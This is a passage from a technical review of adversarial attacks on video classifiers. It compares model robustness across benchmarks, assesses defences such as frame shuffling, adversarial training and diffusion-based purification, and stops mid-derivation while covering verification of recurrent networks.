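VCR-Bench (Plinskiy et al., 2026) is the widest recent comparison of video models. It uses 100 randomly chosen Kinetics-400 videos, a fixed rule for sampling frames, and each model's own resizing and cropping. White-box attacks may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Iterative attacks get 20 steps if white-box and 200 if black-box. The main comparison covers attacks that are both targeted (they aim for one particular wrong label) and adaptive (they take any defence into account).

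The table shows eight of the 19 models, with results averaged over all attacks. The last column is the mean squared change per value, in brightness steps out of 255.

| Model | How it combines frames | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSN | Processes frames separately, averages scores | 67.8% | 58.4% | 7.3 |
| C2D | Processes frames separately, then pools them | 66.9% | 69.2% | 10.4 |
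| TSM | Shifts some features between neighbouring frames | 63.1% | 54.9% | 9.9 |
| TSM with non-local layers | Also compares distant positions and frames | 62.6% | 64.2% | 12.4 |
| R(2+1)D | Alternates filters over space and over time | 47.0% | 76.9% | 13.0 |
| TimeSformer | Divided attention | 75.2% | 66.1% | 10.8 |
| Video Swin | Attention within small blocks of space and time | 74.8% | 62.0% | 11.7 |
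| TAdaFormer | Adapts its filters from frame to frame | 80.0% | 49.5% | 15.7 |

Plinskiy and colleagues conclude that how a model aggregates information over time matters more than whether it is a convolutional network or a transformer. The results support the part of this conclusion about architecture family, because the average attack success rate is similar for the seven convolutional networks (64.3%) and the twelve models with transformer layers (65.8%).

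The evidence that temporal aggregation helps is much weaker. TSN, which has the simplest aggregation method, was more robust than most of the other models, including Video Swin. C2D also processes frames separately, but its attack success rate is 10.8 points higher than TSN's. Adding non-local layers to TSM, which gives it a more powerful way to relate frames, raises the attack success rate by 9.3 points. These comparisons don't show that any kind of aggregation reliably helps, and the models also differ in size, pretraining and clip length.

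TAdaFormer labelled about 80 of the 100 videos correctly, so the 49.5% attack success rate against it has a 95% margin of error of roughly 11 points. The margin for TSN is about 12 points. The 8.9-point gap between the two models could be due to chance, but the 27.4-point gap between TAdaFormer and R(2+1)D probably isn't. This calculation is rough because it treats each success rate as the result of a single attack, while the benchmark averages over several attacks on the same videos.

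A model's average attack success rate also depends on which attacks were run on it. Without a defence, the success rates of seven attacks, pooled over all models, range from 9.6% to 93.0%. Suppose five attacks succeed 93% of the time against some model and two succeed 10% of the time. The average is 69%. If one of the weak attacks doesn't run on that model, the average rises to 79%, although the model is no less robust. Plinskiy and colleagues acknowledge that some combinations may be incompatible. A single run on 100 videos would also give a whole-number percentage for clean accuracy. The reported clean accuracies aren't whole numbers, so each average must combine runs that differ in their videos or settings. A ranking by the strongest attack on each model would be more useful to somebody choosing a secure classifier.

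TAdaFormer's result is harder to dismiss, because the attacks changed its videos more than any other model's and still succeeded least often. Plinskiy and colleagues take the larger distortion as a sign that fooling it requires more visible changes. But the distortion may also be larger because failed attacks run for longer, and can add distortion without getting closer to success. Attacks on TAdaFormer took 18.9 steps on average, against 16.2 for TSN and 12.0 for MViTv2, another transformer. Running the attacks for several hundred steps would show whether TAdaFormer is more robust or just takes longer to attack.

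VCR-Bench doesn't include image classifiers, so it can't show whether video models are more robust than them. The closest model it includes is TSN, a frame-averaging network. Attacks on TSN succeed less often than the 65.2% average for all 19 models, which doesn't support the idea that processing motion makes a model more robust.

*Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability* (2021) compared classifiers that recognise human activities from radar, and also found no clear difference in robustness between a CNN with an LSTM and two purely convolutional networks. Attacks computed directly on the LSTM model succeeded less often under a time limit, but only because the model was large and slow to attack.

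### Similar attacks on images and on video

Żołna and colleagues trained their coloured borders against an image classifier as well as the 3D video network. A one-pixel border cut the image classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from 76.1% to 10.5%, but left the 3D network 65.8% accurate on UCF101. A four-pixel border brought both accuracies close to zero.

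The video model looks far more robust than the image network with the narrow border, but almost equally bad with the wide one. The comparison isn't clean at either width. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and UCF101 only 101, so the image network had many more wrong classes to choose from. The photographs were also twice as wide and high as the video frames, so the attacker could colour about twice as many border pixels. On the other hand, the one-pixel border covered a larger share of the video frame (3.5%) than of the photograph (less than 2%).

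Video models and image classifiers can also be compared by how many queries a black-box attack needs. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2019) expected attacks on video to need about a hundred times as many queries as attacks on images, because a video has about a hundred times as many values. They estimated that image attacks at the time needed roughly 10,000 queries on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32×32 pixels, and 100,000 on ImageNet.

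The video attack V-BAD starts with a rough perturbation for each frame, which it gets by attacking ordinary image networks. It then divides every frame into 64 patches and queries the video model to estimate one weight per patch, which sets the strength and direction of that part of the perturbation. For a 32-frame clip, it estimates 2,048 weights instead of millions of pixel values. V-BAD takes a step in the resulting direction and repeats the process, keeping every pixel value within 0.05 of its original on a scale from 0 to 1.

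The table gives average queries per successful attack, with success rates in brackets. The middle column shows an image attack that Jiang and colleagues adapted to video. It estimates the effect of each pixel separately. The untargeted version of V-BAD, which accepts any wrong label, succeeded on every video.

| Target and dataset | V-BAD, targeted | Adapted image attack, targeted | V-BAD, any wrong label |
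|---|---|---|---|
| I3D, UCF101 | 60,687 (98%) | 104,986 (96%) | 3,642 |
| I3D, HMDB51 | 34,260 (97%) | 62,744 (97%) | 1,152 |
| I3D, Kinetics-400 | 54,528 (100%) | 84,380 (97%) | 1,012 |
| CNN with LSTM, UCF101 | 84,294 (93%) | 159,723 (60%) | 784 |
| CNN with LSTM, HMDB51 | 44,944 (98%) | 72,697 (90%) | 197 |
| CNN with LSTM, Kinetics-400 | 70,897 (97%) | 117,368 (85%) | 293 |

V-BAD needed about as many queries as the image attacks on ImageNet. More surprisingly, so did the adapted image attack, which had none of V-BAD's shortcuts for reducing the number of unknowns. The expected hundredfold increase did not appear. (The averages leave out attacks that failed within 300,000 queries, so the cost is understated where the success rate is low.)

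One reason may be that the attacker doesn't need an accurate gradient. V-BAD's estimates had a cosine similarity of less than 0.005 with the true gradient, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. In the linear model above, an attacker who gets 51% of the signs right and 49% wrong still gets 2% of the largest possible shift, which is enough if the largest shift is more than 50 times the margin.

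Jiang and colleagues conclude that video models are "as vulnerable as image models" to black-box attacks. Their results show that both are vulnerable, and that having many frames doesn't protect a video model from this kind of attack. They don't show that the two are equally vulnerable, because the image figures came from other papers with different networks and limits. Which video model was harder to attack also depended on the attacker's goal. The CNN with an LSTM took more queries than I3D when the attack aimed at a particular label, but fewer when any wrong label would do.

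### Image classifiers on neighbouring frames

Image classifiers can fail on video even when nobody has altered it. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, picked one frame from each of 3,139 videos, together with up to ten frames before it and ten after it, a span of about 0.3 seconds each way. Four people reviewed the frames and discarded any that looked clearly different from the chosen one or had the wrong label. The classifier counted as correct on a video only if it labelled every remaining frame correctly:

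accuracy = 1 − (1/N) Σᵢ max_b L(f(b), yᵢ),

where b ranges over the similar frames around frame i, and L is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. This is the same as measuring robust accuracy against an attacker whose only power is to choose which of the similar frames the classifier receives.

| Classifier and test set | Chosen frame | Worst nearby frame |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 67.5% | 52.5% |
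| ResNet-50 also trained on video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 80.8% | 65.7% |
| ResNet-152 also trained on video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 84.8% | 70.2% |
| Network trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 54.3% | 40.8% |
| ResNet-152 also trained on video frames, YTBB-Robust | 92.9% | 84.7% |

The median drop over all the classifiers was 16 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 10 on YTBB-Robust. Training on video frames raised accuracy substantially but hardly reduced the drop on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. Training against ℓ∞ attacks didn't help much either. To test whether poor compression caused the drop, Shankar and colleagues left out each of the three types of compressed frame in turn. The drop remained between 10 and 14 points, so compression explains at most part of it. The drop was also similar at 25, 29 and 30 frames per second (13 to 17 points).

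A classifier can have a large worst-case drop even if it is wrong on few frames. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, 17% of the frames that the ResNet-152 labelled correctly had at least one neighbour that it mislabelled. If errors on 20 neighbours were independent, an error rate of 1% per frame would produce this. Errors on neighbouring frames surely aren't independent, so the true rate is probably higher. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, measured accuracy at a fixed distance from the first frame instead of taking the worst frame, and the best classifiers lost only about 3%.

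These results favour video models to some extent. If an image classifier is wrong on one frame in 20, averaging over the frames will usually correct the error. Averaging protects against accidents and against an attacker who can only choose frames, but not against one who perturbs every frame, because the errors then all push the average the same way. The changes between neighbouring frames also differ from ordinary adversarial perturbations, and 99.9% of the failures that Gu and colleagues found in videos fell outside the usual definition of an adversarial example. Neither study tested a video model, so the benefit of averaging is an inference.

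### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair comparison would train and test both models on the same videos, with the same labels, resolution and initial pretrained weights. The image classifier would get one frame from each video, and the video model would get 4, 8, 16 or 32. The labels would have to be recognisable from a single frame, or the image classifier would fail even without an attack. Deepfake detection would be a suitable task, because some detectors classify single frames and others classify whole sequences. *Adversarial Deepfakes* (2020) attacked both kinds.

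I3D would be a convenient starting point for the comparison. Before it trains on video, it can't be more robust than the image network it was built from on clips of one repeated photograph, because any perturbation that fools the image network also fools I3D when repeated in every frame. If I3D were more robust after training on real video, the gain would have to come from the training or from differences between frames.

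A fair comparison would need attacks with the same goal and enough steps for the success rate to stop rising. Current studies differ greatly on both. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 steps and looked for the smallest change that would fool an image classifier, while VCR-Bench gives white-box attacks 20 steps within a fixed limit. It would also be misleading to directly compare the image classifier that failed at 1.2 brightness steps with TSN, where the typical change was 2.7 brightness steps and most attacks succeeded. TSN would look more robust, but the attack on it didn't look for the smallest change and had to produce a particular wrong label.

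The comparison should also cover a range of budgets, since both models may fail almost completely at 8/255, as they did with the four-pixel border. Under the same ℓ∞ limit, an attacker can make a change four times as large in ℓ2 norm on a 16-frame clip as on a single frame, so a separate test with equal ℓ2 limits would show how much of any difference comes from the choice of norm. The comparison should measure attack success by the final label of the whole video, using only videos that both models label correctly without an attack. Measuring the difference between two success rates near 50% to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, would take about 770 such videos per model if the two samples were independent. Testing both models on the same videos could reduce that number.

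## Which defences survive an attacker who knows about them?

Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked clips, has been the most effective defence, but it protects only partially. The strongest such model in recent tests labelled about a third of UCF101 clips correctly when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, and only 54% without any attack. Shuffling or filtering the frames can work well against an attacker who ignores the defence, but does very little against one who plans for it. Cleaning videos with a generative model may work better, but the evidence so far comes from the team that invented the method.

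In an adaptive attack, the attacker optimises the perturbation against the defence and the classifier together, treating them as a single model f(P(x)), where P is the defence's preprocessing of the video x and f is the classifier. A good adaptive attack should never do worse than an ordinary one with the same budget, because the attacker can always use the ordinary one instead. A published result in which the adaptive attack does worse therefore suggests that theattack was poorly designed or optimised.

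### Shuffling the frames

Hwang and colleagues base their defence, temporal shuffling, on the finding that networks still classify most clean Kinetics videos correctly when the frames are reordered, while most adversarial perturbations stop working. They attacked four networks with I-FGSM, using 30 small gradient steps and a perturbation limit of 4/255, which reduced I3D's accuracy to 0.3%. When they filled each clip with copies of a single attacked frame, accuracy rose to 61.1%, compared with 69.1% for clips made from a single clean frame. Each copy kept the perturbation made for that frame, but only one copy was in the frame's original position.

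The defence divides the clip into groups of h₂ frames. It replaces each group with h₂ successive frames from a different starting point, chosen at random up to h₁ frames away. With h₁ = 4 and h₂ = 3, for example, frames 14 to 16 may replace frames 10 to 12. It chooses each replacement independently, so some frames appear twice and others drop out. The network classifies ten differently shuffled versions of the clip, and the system combines the results.

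The best settings depend on the network. I3D did best with groups of four frames moved by up to three places. SlowFast needed moves of fewer than four places, because its weak positions are four frames apart and a perturbation moved exactly four places still works.

The table gives accuracy without the defence, then with it. All the networks had labelled these videos correctly before any attack.

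| Network | No attack | I-FGSM | Flicker | One perturbed frame | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 100 → 97.7% | 0.3 → 94.1% | 29.3 → 82.8% | 0.4 → 97.7% | 5.5 → 97.6% |
| SlowFast | 100 → 95.9% | 2.3 → 89.1% | 36.1 → 80.4% | 3.3 → 95.4% | 7.9 → 94.8% |
| ir-CSN | 100 → 88.1% | 8.3 → 70.3% | 31.9 → 71.2% | 9.9 → 86.5% | 13.2 → 74.3% |
| X3D | 100 → 90.8% | 1.8 → 37.6% | 36.7 → 73.3% | 1.7 → 48.3% | 9.2 → 52.2% |

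The results are impressive for a defence that needs no training, but Hwang and colleagues chose the settings using the same videos and I-FGSM attack as in the evaluation.

The last column fails the check above. The adaptive attack uses expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises a perturbation for its average effect over many random orders. It did less damage to the shuffled networks than I-FGSM, which ignores the shuffling. It also did less damage to the undefended networks, so it was probably poorly tuned or had too few steps.

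Hwang and colleagues suggest that EOT fails because there are too many possible orders to cover. Their algorithm allows 419,904 orders for a 32-frame clip under the I3D settings. But an attacker only needs a rough average over these orders, and a sample of a few dozen may be enough.

Another experiment by Hwang and colleagues also suggests that a better adaptive attack exists. They restricted I-FGSM to a static perturbation, the same in every frame, and it still cut accuracy to 17.9% on I3D, 27.5% on SlowFast, 26.6% on ir-CSN and 8.3% on X3D. Shuffling the frames can't move such a perturbation out of place. It would still change the order of the frames underneath, which might weaken the attack somewhat, and they did not report testing static perturbations against the defence. Still, shuffling seems unlikely to reduce the attack's success rate on I3D from 82% to only 2%.

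### Optimising over random orders

An attacker can build a perturbation that survives shuffling as follows:

1. Draw several random orders and apply each one to the current attacked video.
2. Run the model on every shuffled version and compute the gradient for each frame.
3. Undo the shuffles, so that each gradient returns to the frame it came from. If a shuffle used a frame twice, add the two gradients.
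4. Average the gradients over all the orders, and change each pixel value by a small step in the direction that most harms the prediction.
5. Draw new orders and repeat.

Averaging mostly cancels out effects that depend on a frame landing in one particular position, but effects that occur wherever the frame lands add up.

A toy model with four frames of one pixel each shows how an attacker can adapt to a defence that shuffles the frames. The model's score for the correct class is 4x₁ − 2x₂ + 4x₃ − 2x₄. An ordinary attacker lowers the first and third values by ε and raises the other two by ε, which reduces the score by 12ε. If the defence then shuffles the frames, each value is equally likely to get each weight, so the increases and decreases cancel on average. An adaptive attacker instead lowers all four values by ε. This reduces the score by 4ε in every order, because the weights add up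 to 4.

Shuffling helps in the toy model because it triples the perturbation the attacker needs. But it makes a difference only when the attacker's budget is large enough for the ordinary attack and too small for the adaptive one. With a larger budget, the defended model fails too.

Plinskiy and colleagues tested shuffling and several other simple defences with a limit of 8/255, twice the one Hwang and colleagues used for I-FGSM. The table shows robust accuracy, pooled over all the models in the benchmark, for four of the seven attacks. MI-FGSM is I-FGSM with momentum, and the "Korhonen" attack is named in the benchmark after its author. The last column is a version of an attack by Zhang and others that uses LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look.

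| Defence | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | Korhonen | Zhang, LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 7.8% | 9.2% | 3.8% |
| Shuffling | 5.3% | 8.8% | 24.9% | 3.6% |
| Temporal median | 3.8% | 4.8% | 8.7% | 2.9% |
| Gaussian blur | 5.2% | 9.5% | 34.7% | 4.4% |
| Cropping and resizing | 9.2% | 16.1% | 56.0% | 6.8% |
| Rotation | 14.0% | 22.5% | 58.0% | 8.0% |

Shuffling makes practically no difference under I-FGSM. The benchmark's rule is to attack the defended classifier whenever the defence is differentiable or can be approximated. Shuffling only moves values around, so the rule covers it, although the table does not mark which results are adaptive. Plinskiy and colleagues also don't say how many orders the attack averages over, or whether the final test uses a new order, which matters because an attacker who knew the exact order could optimise for it.

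The larger budget and wider range of models may explain part of the gap between 5.3% here and 94.1% for I3D in the original paper. An adaptive attack would explain why almost all of the benefit disappears, which those two differences would not.

Shuffling helps against the Korhonen attack, raising robust accuracy from 9.2% to 24.9%. But rotation and cropping, which don't change the frame order, help more than twice as much. Almost any change to the video seems to weaken the Korhonen perturbation, so the gain from shuffling is little evidence about frame order in particular. An attacker with a choice would use the LPIPS attack, against which none of the defences keeps accuracy above 8%.

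The temporal median filter does worse than no defence. It replaces each pixel value with the middle value from neighbouring frames, which removes a change that appears in only one frame but preserves a similar change that the attacker makes in all of them. The filter also blurs real movement. The success rates reported alongside the accuracies imply that it lowers accuracy on clean video from about 74% to 70%.

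### What temporal processing removes

A filter like this can be very effective when the perturbation was not designed for it. The clearest measurements come from research on protecting people's videos, where the roles are reversed. A person adds a perturbation to their own videos so that nobody can train a video generator to imitate them, and the would-be imitator processes the videos to remove it. Huang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection*, measured how much of the perturbation's effect remains:

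ρ = ‖E(T(V′)) − E(T(V))‖² / ‖E(V′) − E(V)‖²,

where V is the clean video, V′ is the protected one, T is the processing, and E is the encoder that compresses a video before the generator uses it. A value of 1 means that the full effect remains and 0 means that none does.

They tried seven kinds of processing, including averaging each frame with the next, averaging five frames, and dropping a random 30% of frames and filling each gap with the nearest remaining frame. ρ fell to nearly zero under all seven when the perturbation had been optimised separately for each frame.

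Averaging alone shouldn't have such a large effect. If the perturbations in two frames are independent, averaging the frames halves the squared size of the perturbation, and with a linear encoder ρ would still be roughly 0.5. The result of dropping frames is even more surprising, because 70% of the frames keep all their altered pixels. The encoder combines several frames at a time, so the perturbation's effect probably depends on how the altered frames fit together, much as it does in the shuffling experiments.

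Huang and colleagues then designed a perturbation to survive processing. Its nine frames repeat throughout the video. Each is the average of all the earlier ones plus a part of its own, so neighbouring frames receive similar changes. They also optimised the perturbation to keep working after adjacent frames are averaged. The table compares it with an ordinary perturbation optimised for each whole video. The values measure how closely faces from the trained generator resemble the real person, so lower values mean better protection. Without protection, the similarity is 0.623.

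| Processing | Optimised for the video as it is | Optimised for consistency over time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.160 |
| Box filter | 0.463 | 0.136 |
| Gaussian filter | 0.469 | 0.111 |
| Low-pass filter | 0.503 | 0.097 |

The ordinary perturbation is nearly perfect on unfiltered video but loses most of its effect when the video is filtered. The perturbation that stays consistent across frames is weaker on unfiltered video but still works after any of the three filters, none of which Huang and colleagues used in training. When they removed the built-in similarity between frames and trained only against averaging, filtering raised the similarity to the real person from 0.010 to between 0.22 and 0.31. Training against one filter therefore gives some protection against others, and keeping the perturbation consistent over time gives more.

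These experiments concern a generator's encoder and allow perturbations of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 25/255), so the numbers may not carry over to action classifiers. But the pattern fits the benchmark's result for the median filter, which gave no protection against an attacker who could take it into account.

### Training on attacked clips

Adversarial training changes the model itself. It looks for parameters θ that solve

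min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where L is the loss, a number that grows as the correct label y becomes less likely, and E is the average over the training clips. The inner part finds the most harmful perturbation for each clip, and the outer part adjusts the model to label the perturbed clip correctly. In practice, the inner part is usually projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeatedly adds α times the sign of the gradient to δ and cuts off any value that exceeds ε.

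Every PGD step takes a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary training step. Adversarial training with M attack steps therefore takes M + 1 times as much computation per clip as normal training, or 11 times as much with ten attack steps. If a network processes the 16 frames of a clip separately, one of these ten-attack training steps on that clip takes as much computation as 176 ordinary steps on single images.

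Kinfu and Vidal (2022), in *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*, tried this on UCF101 with a large 3D network pretrained on Kinetics-700. The strength of PGD depended heavily on α, and the best value was about 0.2(ε + 1), or 1.8 for ε = 8, with α and ε measured in brightness steps. The table shows how networks trained with different attacks performed against well-tuned PGD.

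| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 2.7% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| ε = 8, best step size | 28.8% | 20.5% | 13.9% | 10.6% |
| ε = 8, step size 8 | 64.1% | 39.9% | 23.3% | 13.6% |
| ε = 4, step size 4 | 70.1% | 40.5% | 19.9% | 12.8% |
| ε = 12, step size 12 | 34.3% | 24.8% | 17.8% | 13.5% |
| ε rising from 0 to 12 | 61.1% | 42.2% | 29.2% | 21.0% |

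Training with the strongest attack at ε = 8 produced a worse network than training with a badly tuned attack. This may be because the network gets nearly every attacked clip wrong at the start and has trouble learning from them. The last row supports this explanation, since increasing ε gradually gave the best robust accuracy. When Kinfu and Vidal reversed the schedule, lowering ε from 12 to 0, accuracy at 8/255 was only 11.5%.

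They also conclude that training with a smaller ε than the attacker will use is better, but their results only partly support this. Training at ε = 8 did as well as training at 12 when the test used 12, but training at 4 did worse than training at 8 when the test used 8.

Even the best network in the table loses 31 points of clean accuracy and gets seven in ten clips wrong at 8/255. Kinfu and Vidal reported a much better 63.8% after adding a second network that cleans the video first. However, they did not attack that second network, so the figure doesn't measure accuracy against an attacker who knows about it.

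Kinfu and Vidal got better results in another experiment, where they trained on four attacks that each change only part of a video. Two perturb the frames that affect the loss most, one perturbs a random patch, and one perturbs the border. During training, they favoured whichever attack currently caused the highest loss. They tested the network on 100 videos and left a fifth attack, the colour flicker of Pony and colleagues, out of training to see whether the robustness would carry over to it.

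| Attack | Ordinary training | Training on four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.0% | 92.6% |
| Important frames, one at a time | 0% | 74.9% |
| Random patch | 7.0% | 67.5% |
| Border | 0% | 80.2% |
| Flicker, not used in training | 42.3% | 53.1% |

The network became far more robust to the attacks it trained on and lost almost no clean accuracy. It gained only 11 points against flicker, and some of that could be chance because the test set had 100 videos. An attacker who knows which attacks the defender trained on therefore has good reason to choose a different one.

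Mu and colleagues' attack, which can fool I3D through a single frame, has also been used in training. Lancaster University's *Enhancing robustness in video recognition models* announces an extended version of their paper on this use but gives no accuracy figures.

### An attack built for the defended model

Adversarial training has no pre-processing step for an attacker to get around, so any white-box attack already takes the defence into account. A more specialised attack can still do much better. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts*, showed this for models in which a small router selects which of several networks, called experts, to use. Their main model has four experts and uses one for each clip.

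Ordinary PGD treats the whole model as one function. Wang and colleagues' joint attack perturbs the clip both to make the model's final answer wrong and to push the router towards the expert that the router rated lowest for the clean clip, which they assume is the easiest to fool. The attack also rewards a large change in output for a given change in input, and sets the step size separately for each frame.

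They also developed a matching defence, J-TLAT. In every pass through the data, it first trains the router to make the same choice under attack, then trains the weak experts that the attack exposes, and finally trains the whole model. The table gives accuracy on UCF101 at 8/255. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks for testing defences.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack | Joint attack |
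|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 49.2% | 19.2% | 21.4% | 6.2% |
| Kinfu and Vidal's method | 49.7% | 23.1% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| J-TLAT | 54.3% | 36.4% | 34.3% | 34.0% |

Kinfu and Vidal's method looks slightly better than standard adversarial training under the two general attacks, PGD and AutoAttack, but fails completely under the joint attack. Someone who ran only the first two would have concluded that about a fifth of the predictions were safe.

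J-TLAT keeps about a third of its predictions under every attack in the table. Wang and colleagues trained it on attacks similar to the joint attack, so its 34.0% against that attack is unsurprising. The AutoAttack result is more reassuring because J-TLAT wasn't trained on AutoAttack. But AutoAttack damaged the model with standard adversarial training less than plain PGD did, so AutoAttack may not have been well adapted to video.

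Wang and colleagues also report that the model's sensitivity, measured as the change in output relative to the change in input, fell from 596 with standard adversarial training to 2.3 with J-TLAT. This is weaker evidence than the accuracies, because dividing all of a model's scores by ten would also lower its measured sensitivity without changing any predicted label. A better test would be an attack designed against J-TLAT, as the joint attack was against mixture-of-experts models.

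### Cleaning the video with a diffusion model

A defender can try to remove the perturbation from the video without retraining the classifier. *VideoPure* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with a diffusion model, a generative network that learns to turn noise into realistic video step by step. The idea is to add enough noise to drown out the perturbation, then use the diffusion model to restore a clean video.

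VideoPure first compresses each frame to an eighth of its width and height. It then adds noise that the diffusion model predicts, carrying the prediction for the first frame over to later ones. This preserves more of the video's structure than random noise would. As the model removes the noise, VideoPure adjusts the result of every step to take out the perturbation and keep the frames consistent. Finally, the classifier labels the video from each of these steps, and VideoPure chooses the final label by vote.

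Jiang and colleagues tested VideoPure adaptively with four combinations of attack methods. Three use a shortcut called BPDA, which runs the full cleaning process to get the classifier's output but computes the gradient as if cleaning had changed nothing. This saves much memory and is reasonable if the cleaned video resembles the original. One of the three also averages over repeated runs, as in the attack on shuffling. The fourth uses DiffAttack, which computes gradients through the diffusion process one segment at a time. This follows the defence more closely but takes longer.

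Jiang and colleagues report that VideoPure did better overall than other cleaning methods. This is stronger evidence than a test against attackers who ignore the defence, but it may still overstate VideoPure's robustness. They say the vote is meant to "trap the attack optimization in a local optimum", a solution that looks best only among its close neighbours. This makes a harmful perturbation harder to find, but doesn't show that none exists. Kinfu and Vidal point out that several earlier image defences gave a false sense of robustness because they hid useful gradients from the attacker. Attacks with more steps and many different starting points would test whether the same is true of VideoPure. Plinskiy and colleagues include VideoPure in their benchmark's software, but their published table of defences has no result for it.

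## What can be proved about recurrent networks?

Researchers can prove that a small recurrent network keeps its prediction under small perturbations, even when the attacker perturbs every frame. The longest sequence reported in these tests had 45 steps, in plain recurrent networks with up to 128 hidden units. Proofs are harder for LSTMs, and the largest ones tested had 14 steps with 32 hidden units, or four steps with 128. On handwritten digits, the proofs cover changes of about 0.01 to 0.02 per pixel value. Attacks on some of the same networks needed changes more than ten times as large to succeed, and nobody knows where between these sizes the networks start to fail.

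None of these tests used video. The frames were slices of a picture, pen movements, sound features or words.

### One frame or two

Suppose a network receives two frames with one value each, x₁ and x₂, and picks the correct class whenever the score x₁ + x₂ is above zero. Both clean values are 0.75, so the clean score is 1.5. An attacker who can change a frame by up to ε = 1 can lower the score to −0.25 + 0.75 = 0.5 by changing one frame, which leaves the prediction correct, or to −0.25 − 0.25 = −0.5 by changing both, which makes it wrong.

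A one-frame certificate therefore doesn't cover changes to two frames, and the gap between one-frame and multi-frame attacks grows with the length of the sequence. If the score is a weighted sum of T frames with weights wₜ, an attacker who can change one frame can lower it by up to ε maxₜ|wₜ|, and one who can change every frame can lower it by up to ε Σₜ|wₜ|. With 16 equal weights, the second amount is 16 times the first.

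### Enclosing every possible state

Because real networks are nonlinear, the verifier has to work with a set that encloses all allowed inputs. For a recurrent network, it works one time step at a time. It computes a set containing every hidden state the network could reach after the first frame, combines that set with the allowed values of the next frame, and repeats this until the last frame. It then checks that the correct class has the highest score for every state in the final set.

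The simplest sets are intervals. Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps a lower and an upper bound for every value and updates both at each layer. It is fast, but it ignores how the values depend on one another. Suppose a hidden state has two values, u and v, and each step replaces them with (u − v)/√2 and (u + v)/√2. This rotates the point (u, v) by 45 degrees around the origin, so the point returns to where it started every eight steps. If u and v start between −0.01 and 0.01, they are back in that range after eight steps and after 16. But IBP treats u and v as unrelated, so its intervals get √2 times wider at every step, reaching ±0.16 after eight steps and ±2.56 after 16.

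A zonotope avoids this problem by keeping track of shared causes. It is the set of all points

z = c + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + g_Nη_N,

where c is the centre, the g's are fixed vectors and each η can take any value from −1 to 1. If two hidden values depend on the same pixel, they share an η, and its effects cancel when the network subtracts one value from the other. Multiplying by a weight matrix W and adding b gives another zonotope, with centre Wc + b and vectors Wgᵢ, and this step is exact. In the rotation example, a zonotope therefore gives the right range after any number of steps.

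The activation functions cause the errors that remain. The tanh function bends the set, so the result is no longer a zonotope, and the verifier has to enclose the curve between two parallel lines. For inputs from 0 to 1, it can use

0.76x ≤ tanh x ≤ 0.76x + 0.083.

The verifier must allow for any value in this band, although the network can only produce values on the curve. For inputs from 0 to 2, the best band with parallel lines along the chord is 0.285 high, about 3.4 times as high as for an interval half as wide. The verifier must bound the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), in the same way.

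A recurrent network feeds the enlarged set back into itself. If each step multiplies the earlier error by r and adds a new error β, the total after T steps is β(1 + r + r² + … + r^(T−1)). After 45 steps, the total is 9.9β for r = 0.9 and 719β for r = 1.1. In practice β grows too, because a wider set needs a higher band. Zhang and colleagues point out that the bands are looser when all frames are perturbed than when only one is, because the sets are larger from the start.

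### Planes for the gates of an LSTM

An LSTM multiplies its gates by other values. For example, its hidden state is hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ), where the output gate oₜ is a sigmoid. A product such as σ(x)·tanh(y) depends on two variables, so its graph is a curved surface, and the verifier must bound it with one plane above and one below.

If x and y both range from −1 to 1, the product σ(x)·tanh(y) lies between −0.557 and 0.557. Two horizontal planes at those heights enclose its surface with a constant gap of 1.11. The tilted planes 0.3y + 0.081x + 0.177 and 0.3y − 0.081x − 0.177 also enclose it, but with an average gap of only 0.35. The smaller gap matters a great deal because an LSTM has three such products for every hidden unit at every step.

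### From unrolling to POPQORN

A recurrent network that runs for T steps is equivalent to an ordinary network with T layers that share their weights. Early verifiers used this equivalence. *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (Pal and Johnson, 2023) describes one called RNSVerify, which unrolls the network and passes it to a mixed-integer solver. The computation required rises steeply with the number of steps.

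Another early tool, RnnVerify, avoids unrolling by looking for an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves. For example, if the state starts at zero and follows hₜ = 0.5hₜ₋₁ + xₜ, with |xₜ| ≤ 0.1, then |hₜ| ≤ 0.2 at every step, because 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2. Such a proof holds for sequences of any length, but the verifier must first find a suitable invariant.

Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, developed a method that handles plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs. It starts at the output and works backwards. To find an upper bound on a class score, it replaces each tanh in the last step with its upper line if the weight on it is positive, and with its lower line if the weight is negative. This leaves a linear expression in the previous hidden state. POPQORN repeats the procedure, using planes for the gate products, until only the input frames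 remain:

F(X) ≤ Σₖ Aₖxₖ + B.

If every frame xₖ lies within ε of its clean value x⁰ₖ in the ℓp norm, the score can't exceed

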